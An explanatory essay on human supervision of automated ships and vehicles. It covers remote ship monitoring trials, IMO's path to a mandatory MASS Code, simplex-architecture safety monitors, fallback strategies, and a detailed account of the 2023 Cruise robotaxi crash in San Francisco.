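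Man and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* that human-factors problems could remain even when every technical component was reliable, and they pointed to the limits of operators' perception as a major challenge. They had built a prototype control station on top of a full ship's bridge system and asked six people to monitor and control simulated unmanned cargo ships. They assessed the participants' performance and how well the participants thought they understood the situation. A trial with six participants could reveal problems but could not show how common they would be.

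A ship's bridge works partly because everything is around the person using it, so a control centre that copies its screens may not work as well. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology developed a workstation for remote operators over seven rounds of design. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* quotes one of them, Ole Andreas Alsos, as saying that remote operation is about "creating presence". A sense of presence may help an operator notice trouble sooner, but timed trials would be needed to measure how much sooner.

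There is also little evidence on how long operators need to understand a scene at sea. One approach is to study a handover that ships already practise, in which the watch officer calls the captain to the bridge when a situation becomes difficult. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* reports a survey of experienced master mariners about when an officer should do this and whether the timing depends on factors such as traffic, weather and the captain's own experience. Their answers could help designers decide when an automated ship should alert its operator. But an operator ashore may have only the alert and the screens, whereas a captain can ask the officer what has happened.

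### Who watches the ships now in service

The best-known automated cargo ship is probably the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric vessel that carries up to 120 standard containers, according to *Is Fullautonomy the Way to Go Towards Maximizing the Ocean Potentials*. The fertiliser company Yara had planned to run it without a crew by 2020. The ship entered commercial service in 2022 on a short route through Norwegian coastal waters, with a crew aboard and a monitoring centre ashore in Horten.

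Japan has tried automation on several types of ship through MEGURI2040, a programme funded by the Nippon Foundation. In early 2022 the container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip of about 790 km between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay. The automated system navigated for more than 97% of the time in each direction. A crew stayed aboard, and staff at a shore centre monitored the ship and could control it remotely. The percentage is impressive given how busy Tokyo Bay is, but we can't infer much about safety from it without knowing what happened during the rest of the time, or what the crew would have had to do if the system had made a mistake.

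In a later phase, the programme put automation on ships in regular service, including the container ship *Genbu* and the passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, and developed a shore centre that can support several ships. These ships also sail with crews.

In all these cases the shore centre supervises in addition to trained seafarers on the bridge. This is a sensible way to introduce the technology, but as with safety drivers, the crew deserves part of the credit for a good safety record. To learn whether the shore centre could manage alone, a company could record each time the crew noticed something first.

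The industry seems to have lowered its ambitions. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention is moving from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. Kei is a vice president at the classification society ABS, so the view is informed, but ABS also has a commercial interest in approving such systems.

### Reducing the crew

Owners' main economic reasons for removing people from ships are to save wages and to do without cabins, heating, ventilation and a galley. *Human Factor Issues in Remote Ship Operations* lists lower operating and maintenance costs, more room for cargo and greater safety among the promised benefits, but warns of considerable uncertainty about how people will work with the machines and with each other. *Is Fullautonomy the Way to Go* adds that removing the crew raises infrastructure costs.

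Some shipowners have been sceptical. In 2018 Søren Skou, then chief executive of the container line Maersk, said he did not expect authorities to let its largest ships sail without people on board during his time in the job. That year, a study for the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, predicted no shortage of work for seafarers over the next two decades.

Seafarers were more worried. In a 2018 survey of nearly 900 maritime professionals by the Nautilus Federation, a group of unions, more than 80% saw automation as a threat to jobs, and a similar share thought unmanned ships threatened safety. Most also thought automation could make shipping safer, so they objected more to ships without crews than to the technology.

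The safety argument for keeping a crew aboard is strongest for emergencies that don't involve navigation. A crew can fight a fire, stop a leak, free a jammed valve or pull someone out of the water, while an operator ashore can only use equipment that the designers thought to automate. But removing the crew also removes their risk of drowning, and an operator who sleeps at home may be less tired than an officer at the end of a long voyage. It probably makes sense to remove crews from short, sheltered routes with help nearby before removing them from ocean crossings, even though ships on ocean crossings have much more time to avoid a collision.

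Moving one ship's watch ashore may save few navigators. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A conventional ship commonly has three officers sharing the watch, plus others on leave. Saving more requires each operator to supervise several ships, which made people perform worse in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues.

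Owners could have operators supervise several ships only on the open sea and concentrate on one in harbour. This would fit the time available much better, but it requires enough extra staff for busy periods, because ships that share a route or a tide may all reach port at once. Man and Persson, who studied future control centres for electric ferries, also note that operators may have to supervise multiple vessels. Ferries spend much of their time near harbours, so they have fewer quiet hours when they could share an operator.

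### The path to a mandatory code

IMO intends to base a binding MASS Code on experience gained under the current one. IMO (2026) plans to re-establish a working group at the Maritime Safety Committee's next session, in December 2026, to develop a framework for this experience-building phase. Infomarine reports that the committee already produced a draft in May, and the U.S. Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise it at the December session. The framework will determine what data governments submit about the ships they approve.

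Several IMO bodies will review the existing Code in the meantime. Work on the mandatory version is due to begin in 2028, and a new chapter of SOLAS would bring it into force on 1 January 2032. gCaptain reports that IMO has put off deciding whether to extend the Code to passenger vessels until it has more experience. Ferries such as those in the Norwegian experiment will therefore depend on national rules for now.

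Shipping Australia, an industry body, argues that the experience-building phase should be a stress test of whether the Code works in practice rather than a passive reporting exercise. Accident counts alone would be a weak test. Suppose 50 ships each sail 6,000 hours a year for three years without a serious accident. Under the formula for failure-free testing, this would show with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen less than once in 300,000 hours, or once in 50 years of operation for each ship.

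Governments could learn more by collecting data on every intervention, including when the operator could first have known of the problem, when the operator gave the first command and the last moment at which a command would have worked. They would also need data on cases in which an onboard crew stepped in before the shore centre did. The Code already calls for records detailed enough to reconstruct a ship's operations, including automated decisions, but it requires companies to keep them for only 30 days. If nobody reports a near miss within a month, its records could be lost.

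IMO's road map includes four interim summaries of the data, a comprehensive report and an assessment of whether the mandatory code is mature enough. That assessment could lead IMO to change the 2032 date.

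## What the machine does when nobody intervenes

Some supervisors will always act too late or not at all, so designers have to decide what the vehicle does then. They can give the supervisor more time, mainly by making the vehicle slower or limiting where it runs. They can also have the vehicle bring itself to a safe state. This works only if the vehicle can detect that it is in danger and the chosen state is in fact safe.

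### Ways to gain time

Lower speed helps twice. If a hazard comes into view *d* metres ahead of a vehicle that travels at *v* metres per second and brakes at *a*, the time left before braking must begin is:

window = d/v − v/(2a)

The first term is the time to reach the hazard. The second is the part of that time used up by the stopping distance, v²/(2a). As the vehicle slows, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The table is for a hazard 60 metres ahead and braking at 6 m/s².

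| Speed | Time to reach the hazard | Stopping distance | Time left before braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h | 3.1 seconds | 32 m | 1.5 seconds |
| 35 km/h | 6.2 seconds | 8 m | 5.4 seconds |

Halving the speed makes the window almost four times as long. With the response times from the earlier worked example, the miss probability falls from 92% to 14%.

A car doing 35 km/h on an open motorway would itself be a hazard, though. BMW's 60 km/h limit made sense mainly because traffic jams are already slow. Designers therefore often combine a speed limit with a narrower operational design domain.

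In the earlier fog example, keeping the vehicle out of fog would reduce harmful failures from one in 130,000 hours to about one in 520,000, but would also remove a twentieth of the driving time. If the vehicle detects the fog late, however, it has to carry out its fallback in the conditions that the designers excluded.

Predicting a limit earlier also gains time. For example, a car can predict its motorway exit several kilometres in advance. This works only for things that somebody has already recorded, so it does not work for most pedestrians.

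### A simple monitor for a complex controller

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the *simplex architecture*, which lets a machine use software that nobody can verify. A complex controller does the normal work, and a decision module switches to a much simpler safety controller when danger is close. Engineers need to certify only the safety controller and the decision module. *S3A* (2012) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its uses.

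The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *recoverable* if the safety controller can keep the system safe from that point on. The module has to switch while the vehicle is still in a recoverable state, early enough to allow for what could happen before its next check.

Suppose a shuttle bus travels at 20 km/h and its safety controller can only brake, at 3 m/s². The bus needs 5.1 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the bus could travel another 1.7 metres before braking starts. The module therefore has to switch to the safety controller while the obstacle is still at least 6.8 metres away. A larger margin would allow for ice but cause more unnecessary stops.

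Aviation has used such arrangements for years. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. American fighter jets carry Auto GCAS, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its safety controller makes one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The standard ASTM F3269, whose first version in 2017 covered unmanned aircraft, sets out how to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions in this way. On railways, automatic train protection does much the same for the software that drives the train.

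A simplex design also makes software updates easier. A developer can retrain the complex controller without touching the certified parts, so the evidence for those parts remains valid. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the complex controller, one crash could disable all three. Some designs therefore put the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip.

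### What the monitor must sense

To decide when to switch, a vehicle's monitor needs to know:

- the vehicle's position, speed and direction
- how hard it can brake or turn at that moment, given the grip and the load
- how far away the hazard is
- how the hazard could move before the vehicle stops
- whether the sensors, computers and brakes are working
- whether the fallback is available, for example whether the hard shoulder is free

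Conventional equipment can supply nearly all of this for a fighter jet or a train on a closed line. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain, which doesn't change. On the closed line, the signalling shows where other trains are.

On a city street, the monitor has to account for pedestrians. If it gets its list of pedestrians from the learned perception software, it misses anyone the software misses. It can then prove only that the planned path avoids the pedestrians on the list. *Certified Control* states that a monitor deserves trust only if passing its check is enough to ensure safety. This check doesn't meet that condition, because a path can pass it and still hit a pedestrian who isn't on the list.

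One remedy is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. A lidar can detect something solid on the road without classifying it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the simplex idea to perception because copies of a learned component tend to share its faults, while different kinds of sensors or algorithms are less likely to fail in the same way.

Such a monitor could detect a solid object in the vehicle's path, but it can't predict which person on the pavement is about to step out. If it braked for everyone who might, the car would hardly move, and if it braked only once somebody had entered the lane, it would often be too late. It would also miss hazards that don't block the road, as in the Austin school bus case.

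### Is a stopped vehicle safe?

The usual fallback for a road vehicle is a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, other options may carry less risk.

A car that stops in a live motorway lane depends on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 147 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 93 km/h.

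A car that stops in a tunnel can block the way out and may lose its link to remote staff. If it is on fire, driving it out is usually better. For the same reason, many trains that use long tunnels let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake, so that a burning train can reach the open air before it stops. A train that stops on a bridge may be safe from collision but leave its passengers with no way to get off.

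A ship that stops its engine in a two-knot current drifts 400 metres in about six and a half minutes, and its rudder does little unless water is flowing past it. Near rocks, holding position under power or anchoring may be safer than stopping the engine.

The robotaxi company Cruise, then majority-owned by General Motors, matched its fallbacks to how much the car could still do. A car with a minor fault kept working, and one with a more serious fault pulled over. If the car lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

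This is a sensible order, but both options have drawbacks. Stopping in the lane is simple enough to certify but sometimes leaves the car in a dangerous place. Pulling over gets it out of traffic, though the car has to know what is around and underneath it.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version has many redactions.

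The woman had entered the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan then became consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility.

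The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent calculated that a braking command at that moment would have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent its braking command half a second later. By then the software was no longer tracking her as a pedestrian and was responding only to an occupied space ahead.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also suggested that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, since the first collision happened two seconds before the last moment to brake.

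The table covers what happened next. The timing of the remote staff's connection comes from Koopman, who merged several timelines in the report.

| Time after impact | Robotaxi | Remote staff in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Hits the woman at 18.6 mph; wrongly registers a side impact | Not connected |
| 1.8 seconds | Stops, then moves off about 0.05 seconds later | Not connected |
| Within 5 seconds | Pulling over, at up to 7.7 mph | Connect, with slightly delayed video and sound |
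| 5.8 seconds | Detects that its wheels are turning at different speeds; begins to stop | Connected |
| 8.8 seconds | Stops after dragging her about 6 metres | Connected |
| 8 minutes | Stationary | Emergency crews ask them to keep it there |

The pull-over had two main causes. Just before impact, the lidars could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a move to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error led the software to reject the position.

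Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a monitor looking for broken parts would have detected nothing when the car moved off. A simple check on wheel speeds ended the dragging, which it did by detecting that something was wrong, without detecting a person. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. A check this simple could be certified, but it worked only after the woman had been under the moving car for about four seconds.

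The remote staff had no realistic chance to prevent the dragging, and even an instant command to stop could only have shortened it. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one operator saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. The immediate pull-over made a serious injury worse, and Cruise's report gives no reason for it beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that it may have been a response to criticism of robotaxis for blocking lanes.

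NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) records a recall of 950 vehicles because the software could wrongly move a car to the roadside after a crash, increasing the risk of injury. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it said the company had not disclosed the pull-over. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

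### What remains for the supervisor

If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 runs non-stop and needs its fallback once every 10,000 hours, the fleet will have two or three fallbacks a day. If one fallback in 1,000 causes harm, that is about one harmful event every 14 months, so even a perfect supervisor could prevent very little harm. Supervisors would spend nearly all their time getting stopped vehicles moving again, which would improve availability more than safety.

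Suppose that one fallback in ten causes harm, which would happen every four days. A supervisor could in principle prevent far more harm, but the fallback may already be under way when they first see the scene. With three seconds to act, the supervisors in the earlier worked example miss half of these cases, so harm still occurs about every eight days. Like Cruise's remote staff, the supervisor has little time left to deal with the hazard. Improving the fallback would prevent much more harm than hiring better supervisors.

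The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission concluded in *Automated Vehicles* (2022) that the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car should not have to monitor it, or respond to events without a takeover request. That is fair to the person, but it means the car's fallback must be reliable.

Availability and safety overlap. The San Francisco blackout showed that a stationary robotaxi can delay an ambulance, so getting it moving may also protect someone. A supervisor aboard can also do more. Koopman believes that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

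Designers can also choose a fallback that leaves the supervisor time to act. If the robotaxi had stayed where it first stopped, its remote staff would have had minutes to look at the video and call for help. They might still have judged badly. Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor after hearing from the remote centre. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that anyone at Cruise did.
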